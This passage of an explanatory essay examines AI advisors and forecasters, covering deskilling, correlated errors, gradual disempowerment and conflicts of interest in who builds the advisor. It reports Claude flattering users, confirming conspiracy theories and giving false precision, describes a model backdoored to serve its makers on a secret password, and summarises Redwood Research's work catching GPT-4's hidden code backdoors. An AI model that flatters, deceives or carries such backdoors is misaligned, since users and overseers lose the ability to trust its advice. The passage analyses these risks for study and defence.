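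Other experiments have had mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites one in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But in the forecasting trial described earlier, a deliberately flawed assistant seems to have pulled many of its users in the same wrong direction. Flattery may also make bad advice more tempting. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour.

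The advice didn't make people lastingly happier. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and the difference had gone by the follow-up three weeks later. But three weeks is a short time in which to benefit from changing career, and one chat with GPT-4o is a weak test of an advisor that knows somebody well. When the AI had some personal details about the user, people were slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7%, against 73.6% without them) and felt slightly better at the follow-up. All these figures are self-reported, and some people may have claimed to follow advice that they ignored.

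### Handing over judgement in everyday conversations

A trial can't show how people use AI in everyday life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Another copy of Claude rated how serious each case was, so researchers didn't have to read private messages.

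Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of these harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users mostly asked Claude to make these judgements for them, such as who was right in a quarrel or what to write to a former partner, and they usually accepted the answer without arguing. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed theories about government plots, called users' partners "toxic" and wrote whole romantic exchanges for users to send. Some users later regretted sending what Claude wrote, and one summary of their messages includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

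Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average where they seemed to have acted on false beliefs, perhaps because they still held those beliefs. Training an AI to earn good ratings could therefore make it more likely to take over people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 prompts designed to elicit that behaviour from Claude. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one rated highest by a scoring model of the kind used in training. This did not make Claude much more or less likely to take over people's judgement.

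These rates measure risk, since a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. Anthropic studied its own product with its own model, although the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the AI, the users or the habit of leaving ratings had changed.

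False precision, which means giving an exact answer when nobody could know it, was the second most common way that Claude risked giving people false beliefs, after flattering agreement. For example, a chatbot might make up an 85% chance of divorce. The same number would be useful if it came from a system with a long record of well-calibrated forecasts about marriages, but a user who sees only the number can't tell whether it did.

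### What happens to unaided skill

The most discussed evidence that AI erodes skill comes from four Polish clinics, which introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

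The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which affects how much they find. The patients' sex can't explain the fall, since the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

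*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since found no such evidence. In it, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

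| Doctors | What they had to find | Unaided rate before using AI | Unaided rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The rise among the less experienced doctors almost disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after similar adjustments. A fall that large looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, whose results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. But there were only six of them, and the AI had hardly affected what they found while they were using it (26.7%), so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

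Even if the Polish fall was real, hospitals could still be right to use the AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose AI raises the rate by 8 points when it is on, but lost skill lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Patients overall then benefit if doctors have the AI for more than 6/(8 + 6), or 43%, of examinations. Lost skill does the most harm where the AI is often unavailable. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI will also exaggerate its benefit if using AI has already made them worse without it.

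Weighing a forecast is more like solving a problem than spotting a polyp. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, people worked through a set of fraction problems, and some of these people had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, and they skipped more problems.

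That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that test by copying. When Liu and colleagues used an unaided test to exclude people instead, those who had used AI scored 71% and those who hadn't scored 77%, and the difference in how often they skipped problems could have been due to chance. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people without AI. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

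*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in other studies. High-school pupils with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice but worse later without it, while another experiment found that AI helped at the time but had no detectable lasting effect on skill. The experiments by Liu and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, so they mainly show that people who skip practice miss its benefits. Nobody knows yet whether years of asking for forecasts would make people worse at thinking about the future. The cost of advice may matter, though. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

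### Losing the power to refuse

People who lose skill by relying on AI can then lose the power to overrule it, even when everyone acts sensibly. In an invented example, an AI recommends what to do about 100 benefit claims and gets 5 wrong. A good caseworker catches 3 of those mistakes and wrongly overrules the AI once, leaving 3 wrong decisions. After years of mostly agreeing with it, she catches only 1 mistake and wrongly overrules it 3 times, leaving 7. She would now do better to accept every recommendation, so her manager has a good reason to stop her from overruling any. But if the AI later starts getting 20 in every 100 claims wrong, nobody in the office will be able to tell.

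*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how something like this could happen to a whole society. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments and companies need them to work, pay taxes and carry out decisions. If ministers order the benefits office to reject people who are obviously ill, some caseworkers will object, resign or talk to journalists, and the office can't run without them. Once an AI handles the claims, ministers no longer need the caseworkers' cooperation.

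Competition pushes companies and governments to replace human judgement with AI. A company that waits for human judgement loses business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each replacement can, by itself, make decisions faster and reduce mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues think that, even without an AI rebellion or a sudden breakthrough, human influence over the economy, culture and the state could shrink until people can't recover it. They consider that outcome an existential catastrophe.

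Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people work with AI assistants and still sign off on everything. If these teams outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects the AI's values more than their own, society could drift away from what people want even while people still hold all the jobs.

A published reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because people may react. Caseworkers could strike while the office still needs some of them, and voters could elect a party that promises to keep human caseworkers. But people are less likely to resist a change that gives them quicker and more accurate decisions, and by the time they want to resist, they may have less bargaining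 power.

Governments also look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do fairly well in most rich democracies, largely because they vote. So an institution that loses one reason to serve people may still have another. But voting only keeps a government in check if voters can tell how well it is treating them, so voters who can no longer judge that for themselves have less control over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a plausible argument about the dangers of relying heavily on AI, but it doesn't measure how far the process has gone.

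### When relying on an advisor is good judgement

People have always relied on the knowledge of others. Patients rely on doctors, drivers on maps, and sailors on tide tables. Ignoring all of them to protect your independence would be poor judgement. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and think losing a skill is a problem only if you needed it to see the world accurately, work out what you value or act on your values. In their view, a sailor who has satellite navigation loses no power over her life if she forgets how to steer by the stars. By that test, it matters little if the couple considering marriage never learn to estimate divorce rates, but they would lose a great deal if they stopped asking themselves what they want from a marriage.

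Relying on AI can also correct people's mistakes. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following an AI's advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a change in income, but it may still be much better than the judgement of someone who would otherwise save nothing.

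The sailor's trust in her almanac is reasonable because she can check its tide predictions against the harbour wall twice a day and compare them with another publisher's tables. If the almanac proved unreliable, she could stay in port or measure the depth with a weighted line. An AI advisor deserves similar trust if people can check its record, consult a second source, and stop using it.

AI forecasters meet the first condition for questions that resolve within a few months, but they barely meet it for advice about the effects of a choice. A second AI is easy to find, although it may share the first one's mistakes. The ability to stop using the AI is the easiest to lose without noticing. A town that wanted to keep that ability could employ an engineer who understands floods, store its own rainfall records and avoid long contracts with one supplier. It could also switch the AI off for a week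 each year to see whether the council still functioned.

Doctors have much more power over patients than an almanac has over a sailor, because doctors control the medicines and tell patients what is wrong with them. The medical profession has responded by training doctors in ethics and treating patient autonomy as a central principle. AI advisors will need similar safeguards if people are to rely on them as heavily as they rely on doctors.

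### Designs that keep people's judgement in use

One simple approach is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's. The town's engineer might write down a 40% chance of a flood, then see that the AI's forecast is 15%. She has had to think about the river herself, and she can investigate why the two estimates differ. After a few years, she will also have a record of when her forecasts were better than the AI's, which she needs to know before overruling it. This practice takes only her time, since the town can still use the better forecast.

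However, people may cling to an estimate once they have written it down. Luettgau and colleagues mention older research in which people rejected advice that conflicted with their existing opinions. If the engineer averages her estimate with the AI's every time, she may make good forecasts worse, as the managers in the Kickstarter example would have done. She could avoid this by recording her estimate but using the AI's unless her record gives her a reason not to.

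*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* recommends that AI systems encourage a first attempt, delay their help or give partial hints, but its experiment didn't test these designs. The evidence for hints is somewhat better. In the high-school maths experiment, a version of the AI that guided pupils through problems largely avoided the harm that unrestricted help did. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites an experiment on recommending exercises, in which people made better decisions on their own after an AI explained its choice by contrasting it with an alternative. A forecaster could do the same by explaining to the engineer why it gave 15% rather than 40%.

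The philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes a more ambitious design in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He thinks that as AI grows more powerful, people who refuse its help may be unable to cope with complicated decisions, while it may quietly steer those who accept towards somebody else's priorities. He is particularly worried about nudges, ways of presenting options that make people more likely to pick a certain one. A nudge in a canteen is fairly harmless, but an AI that nudged everyone all day could control a society without forbidding anything.

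Koralus would instead have AI ask questions to help people reach what he calls erotetic equilibrium, roughly the point where further questions would no longer change their minds. Before giving the couple any forecast, such an advisor might ask whether they both want children and what they would do if one of them had to move abroad for work. Answering would exercise the judgement they most need to keep. But an advisor can still steer people by choosing which questions to ask, just as it can by choosing which outcomes to forecast.

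Koralus offers no experimental evidence for the argument. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which the researchers ran first with students and then with a larger online sample. Participants did four exercises about their career goals, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent built to help them reflect or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. They may have discovered real problems with their plans, or the agent may have unsettled them for no good reason. To find out which, researchers could test whether people are better at telling good advice from bad after such a conversation.

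## Does shared advice make everyone judge alike?

People who keep their own judgement can still decide worse as a group if they all consult the same AI. Suppose a river will peak at 4 metres. One resident expects 3 metres and another expects 5, so their average is right. If an AI then forecasts 3.5 metres and both believe it, each resident is closer to the truth, but their average is half a metre too low.

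### Why groups can beat their members

Groups often judge better than their members because people's errors partly cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the size of the group and on how similar the errors are. Let v be each person's error variance, which is her average squared error if she doesn't tend to guess too high or too low. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. To find the error variance of the average of N people's judgements, you add up N variances of v and N(N − 1) covariances of rv, then divide by N². The result simplifies to:

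v × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As the group grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so the error variance of the group's average never falls below rv. The table applies the formula to 100 people, with invented values for v and r.

| | Each person's error variance | Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, independent errors | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
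| Without AI, partly shared errors | 1 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| With AI advice | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

If people's errors were independent before they used the AI, it would make each person's judgment better and the group's twenty times worse. But people who read the same newspapers and went to similar schools already share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the AI would help the group as well as its members. It starts to help the group when the correlation rises above about 0.19.

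The correlation matters when people pool their judgements in a vote, a committee or a betting market. A hundred patients each deciding about their own knee should mostly want v to be as low as possible.

### What happens when people share an AI

People's errors can be highly correlated even if everyone uses the AI sensibly. Suppose people only want to be right, unlike fund managers who follow a public forecast partly to match each other. Suppose also that the AI's error variance is 1/3, each person's is 1, and the AI's errors are unrelated to people's own. Each person does best by giving the AI's answer a weight of 3/4 and their own a weight of 1/4, which lowers their error variance to 0.25. But everyone's answer now contains three quarters of the same AI error, which averaging can't remove. The correlation between their errors is 0.75, and the average of 100 people's answers has an error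 variance of 0.19.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses a mathematical model to show how the average of experts' judgments can give an AI's opinion too much weight. This can happen because the opinion is useful to each expert, so they all draw on it.

Experiments haven't shown that shared advice usually makes people judge alike. Schoenegger and colleagues ran a trial with 991 people and found no consistent evidence that AI assistants made forecasts less diverse or the crowd less accurate.

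AI can even make people's errors less similar. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked medical novices to look for lung cancer in scans. Those who had an AI's help while diagnosing were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those who never had it. The researchers then simulated panels in which two novices gave a diagnosis and a third broke any tie, and measured how far each panel's accuracy fell short of what it would have been if the novices' errors were independent. The shortfall was 0.06 for novices who never had AI, 0.02 for those who used it while diagnosing, and 0.07 for those who used it only in training.

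The novices probably shared many blind spots that the AI didn't have. They also didn't simply copy the AI, and disagreed with it about two thirds of the time when it was wrong. People who accept an AI's number without looking at the evidence may well get the opposite result.

### How similar the AIs are

AIs from different companies often make the same mistakes, so people's errors may be correlated even if everyone uses a different AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave 568 old forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, averaging three such models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones would.

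That figure overstates how many mistakes the models share, because chance affects all of their errors at once. Suppose two models both give a fair coin about a 50% chance of heads. They will both be about 0.5 too low if it lands heads and 0.5 too high if it lands tails, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even though neither made a mistake. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research and didn't measure individual people on the same questions. The break-even correlation of 0.19 is near the middle of that range, so if the range is right, AI advice like that in the table would help some groups and harm others.

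The models in Spiro's test were also older and couldn't search the web. Better models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for models that came from the same company.

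Spiro also looked for signs that AI was already influencing human forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions open when ChatGPT came out, the crowd's forecasts didn't move detectably towards the models' answers beyond what new evidence would explain. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Before ChatGPT, people already tended to overestimate the chances of events in much the same subjects as the models did. This comparison covered only five subjects, but it suggests that AI may repeat mistakes people already share.

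AIs may also give everyone the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and scored how similar their answers were. Different models' answers to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

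Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison is too easy. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, but pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared wording doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

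Similar ideas matter because someone has to think of an option before anyone can forecast its effects. If every council asks an AI how to prevent floods and the AI always suggests a barrier, the councils might never ask what restoring a marsh upstream would do.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

A shared tool can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

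Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. One brilliant candidate applies along with hundreds of ordinary ones. A manager ranks her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either misses her, she is too far down that list to be hired from it. If two firms rely on their own managers, who err independently, one of the firms will hire her 75% of the time, because the second manager may spot her when the first doesn't. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so one of them will hire her only 70% of the time.

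Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. Each has a 35% chance of hiring her while both use it, but a firm that went back to its manager while its rival kept the algorithm would have a 32.5% chance. An algorithm that found her more than 75% of the time would leave both firms better off. But ten firms with independent managers would find her 99.9% of the time, and few algorithms could match that.

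The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow advice, and concludes that, in its model, monoculture doesn't seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare.

The effect on particular people can be much larger. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank them, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would have rejected, but others may have been good candidates whom the models undervalued for the same reason.

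### Agreeing about facts

Defenders of AI forecasting can reply that people ought to agree about facts, as sailors do when they all use the same tide predictions. If an AI's error variance were 0.005, everyone who copied it would be more accurate than the averaged estimate of 100 independent people in the table.

People can also agree about facts and still disagree about values. Even if everyone in the flood-prone town believed the same forecast, the mother by the river, the shopkeeper and the birdwatcher could disagree about the barrier.

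This is a good reply as long as the AI is accurate and sticks to forecasting, but it is weaker if people also ask the AI what they should want. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many AI answers, and found that AI judges matched these ratings less well when people's preferences differed. An AI that recommends what most people would like may give poor advice to the birdwatcher.

The reply is also weaker when a shared error would do great harm. Suppose 100 towns each build a barrier that has a 5% chance of failing, and the national relief fund can help only ten towns at once. If each town has its own engineer and the engineers' mistakes are independent, there is about a 1% chance that more than ten barriers fail. If all the towns use the same AI design, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere, there is a 5% chance that all 100 fail and 90 towns get no help. Five barriers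 fail on average in both cases. Even if the AI design had only a 2% chance of failing, the country might reasonably prefer the engineers.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

People often notice a mistake because somebody disagrees with it, but advisors who all make the same mistake agree just as they would if they were all right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows how far a unanimous answer deserves trust. If five independent AIs are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. But if the five always make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous and still right only 70% of the time. Agreement between rival AIs can therefore be weak evidence that they are accurate or honest.

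*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one, and the models would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed, instead of 91%. By a standard formula, the nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

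Disagreement among AIs can be a sign that their errors are independent. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent AIs are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two AIs will dissent 61% of the time. If a council consults 20 AIs on hard questions and never sees dissent, it should suspect that the AIs make the same errors.

People may also become less careful when they have an AI's answer. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. It also made people more confident and less likely to say they didn't know.

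### Trying different things

People learn from each other's choices, and they learn less if they all choose the same thing. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should be free to try different ways of living partly because trying them shows what they are worth.

Suppose ten countries can each choose between two ways of teaching children to read. An AI gives the first method a 60% chance of being better, and every country follows the forecast. Even if the AI is perfectly calibrated, there is a 40% chance that all ten countries will use the worse method and nobody will find out. If one country tried the second method for a year, its chance of using the better method that year would fall to 40%. But if the results were clear, all ten countries could use the better method from then on, raising each country's chance from 60% to 100%.

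Each country would prefer another to go first, though. If an AI advises each country on what is best for its own children this year, it will recommend the first method to all ten. The countries could instead ask which combination of choices would teach them the most, and pay one of them to try the second method. The results might take a decade to appear and would be hard to compare, because countries differ in much more than how they teach reading. But even a rough comparison requires at least one country to try the second method.

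In the reading example, all ten countries want the same thing. Countries with different aims and circumstances would make different choices even if they trusted the same forecaster, so some variety would probably remain.

### Keeping errors independent

The simplest remedy is again to collect people's judgements before they see the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this on ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

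The method did better because people are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people who received its advice took it only 34% of the time, while the second person independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The method worked well overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would be a poor choice where the AI's mistakes are rare but disastrous. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

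A group can also use first judgements to correct for counting the AI too often. Suppose 100 residents expect a flood to do $40 million of damage on average, and an AI says $60 million. If each resident gives the AI a weight of 3/4, as before, their new average is $55 million. If their original errors were independent, the group's best estimate would be only about $41 million, because 100 independent opinions contain much more information than one AI forecast. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would be about $50 million.

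*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes such a correction, which moves the average AI-assisted forecast towards or away from the average first forecast. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the crowd alone and the AI-assisted crowd, and often more accurate. A town could also give extra weight to people who know things the AI doesn't, such as the woman who has watched the river for forty years, but it would need to ask people what they know as well as what they predict.

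Using differently built AIs helps too, if their errors differ. The AI forecasting company Mantic tested five models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. The best combination of five forecasts used two from a model that Mantic had specially trained, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was third best by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score most, because its forecasts were less like the others'. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the score fell by 1.7 points without Grok and by less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or Gemini. The sample was small, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

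Adding more AIs soon stops helping if they are too similar. Kohli found little benefit beyond five judges, and cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion between AIs made groups of different models more accurate but didn't help groups of copies of one model.

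The same survey reports that giving each AI different evidence avoids herding, in which forecasters move towards each other's answers. A council could give one AI the rainfall records and another the flood history, and ask each for a forecast before showing it the other's.

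## Who controls the advisor, and who gets to use it?

A council that consults several AIs still depends on the companies that built them. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman imagines a policymaker who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, and gets back a rule that suits OpenAI very well. The advice may be right, but the policymaker has good reason to doubt it.

An excellent record on elections and oil prices would show that ChatGPT can forecast well. It would be weaker evidence that people can trust its answers about OpenAI, because the company has much more to gain from misleading people about itself than about most elections.

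As with rare disasters, a bias on so few questions would hardly affect the system's scores. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 questions in a tournament matter to OpenAI, and ChatGPT gives each of those ten events a 10% chance when the true chance is 30%. Its average Brier score would be only 0.0004 worse. Checking the ten questions separately might not reveal the bias either, because there is a 38% chance that two or fewer of the events would happen. The regulator's main question is what a rule would cause, so nobody could score the answer.

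In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that a government might force its country's AIs to give slanted forecasts. He also suggests that the training text might bias them unintentionally, even if everyone was trying to prevent it.

### Comparing rival models

Shulman's main remedy is to have rivals build their own models and compare the answers. Computer scientists on the left and right would each train a model to predict events accurately. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine the inside of a neural network, to find what the model represents as true because it helps with prediction. Shulman expects honest models to give the same answers, just as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. A voter who couldn't follow the technical work could still see that both sides had reached the same answer.

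Comparing rival companies' models works best when the companies' interests conflict. If a rule would hurt OpenAI and help Google, and both companies' models predict that it would prevent accidents, that is fairly good evidence that it would. But if a rule would cost every AI company money, all their models might be biased against it. Even without such bias, models can agree because they share the same mistakes.

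Shulman also suggests asking how an argument would look if the interested parties swapped places. The regulator could describe the same rule twice, once as a burden on OpenAI and once as a burden on Google, and see whether ChatGPT's forecast changed. This test could expose favouritism towards one company, but not towards the whole industry.

A model might also pass every test and still be untrustworthy. Its makers could train it to behave normally until it receives a secret password, and then to serve them instead of the user. In 2024 Shulman thought it would be very hard to be sure that another company's or country's AI had no such password. He compared this to checking Windows for hidden weaknesses, where Russian or Chinese security agencies might find one but can't be sure of finding them all.

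A company or country with a large lead may also refuse to let others inspect its best model, since that would give away the source of its advantage. The others could still use a weaker model they trust to question the stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Shulman describes an early experiment on this problem by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in computer code, and tested ways of getting useful code from it without letting the backdoors through. They made some progress but didn't catch every backdoor.

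Most voters can't inspect AI models themselves, so they need inspectors they trust. Shulman recommends independent watchdogs that systematically test the big companies' models for honesty. These watchdogs would have far less money than the companies, but they wouldn't have a product to protect. Governments could give companies a reason to pass the tests by refusing to buy any AI that failed.

### Letting AIs bet against each other

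Alexander would use prediction markets to compare AIs. If two AIs disagree about whether a candidate would make a good president, people can trust the one that makes more money betting, or ignore both and use the market price. AI makes forecasting so cheap that hundreds of systems could bet on each question, and members of the public could submit their own questions.

Traders can profit by correcting a biased forecast in a prediction market if its questions resolve soon. Suppose OpenAI's system gives an event a 20% chance when the true chance is 30%, and its bets push the price of a $1 contract down to 20 cents. Anyone with a more accurate estimate can buy the contract and expect to make up to 10 cents. OpenAI would have to keep losing money to keep the price wrong.

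The incentive is much weaker for distant events. If the contract pays out in ten years and the market pays no interest, an expected gain of 10 cents on 20 cents is only about 4% a year. A trader might do as well by buying government bonds. Markets also have trouble with the regulator's question, because prices that depend on whether a rule passes do not necessarily reflect the rule's effects.

No AI company would control the price, but whoever ran the market would choose the questions and decide how they resolved. Alexander complains that traders in today's markets exploit wording that doesn't match what people thought they were betting on. He expects the largest existing companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, to remain dominant, so the public might end up relying on a few betting companies instead of a few AI companies.

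### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that has no reason to mislead anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this system, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor at the centre of the system and gives a mathematical argument that the predictor would be safe.

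Today's language models learn to imitate human writing, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues think this can teach them human drives and a habit of influencing people. The predictor they propose would learn from much of the same text, but with labels that separate what somebody claimed from what is known to be true. If OpenAI announced that a new model was safe, the training data would record that OpenAI said so. The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the model was safe, and it could attribute the announcement to the company's wish to sell it.

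The training would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, which should remove the incentive, described earlier, to steer people towards whatever makes its forecasts come true. The predictor could still forecast what people would do after hearing its answer.

In the safety argument, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the fraction of all possible predictors that would be dangerous before training, even among those that fit the data equally well. The second is the factor by which training might make a dangerous one more likely. If the fraction is at most one in a billion and the factor is at most 1,000 (invented numbers), the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the fraction to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and the factor to be small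 because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. Both assumptions still need testing.

Even if the argument is right, it wouldn't fully solve the regulator's problem. It assumes that nobody has rigged the predictor's data or starting assumptions. A company could get a falsely reassuring forecast from an honest predictor by leaving reports of AI accidents out of the data. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse of the predictor. The paper sets out what the labelling step must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for it.

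People would also have to decide what counts as harm and write the rules for choosing between forecasts. When two forecasts would each come true if published, as with the bank, separate software would use those rules, which outsiders could inspect, to choose between them. The software would also withhold answers that seemed too likely to cause harm.

Scientist AI doesn't exist yet. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, as still building it. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that LawZero plans to train small models with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. A model as large as the leading ones would cost billions of dollars. Canada and Germany have promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, as LawZero (2026) announced in September. Wiblin quotes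 critics who fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

The funding creates its own conflicts of interest. Canada's AI minister said in LawZero's announcement that the country needs AI systems that "reflect our values and protect our interests". The chipmaker Nvidia has donated computing power, according to LawZero (2026). Someone who asked the predictor whether to restrict Nvidia's sales would have some of the same doubts as the regulator who asked ChatGPT about OpenAI, although none of this shows that the predictor would be biased.

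### How persuasive AI can be

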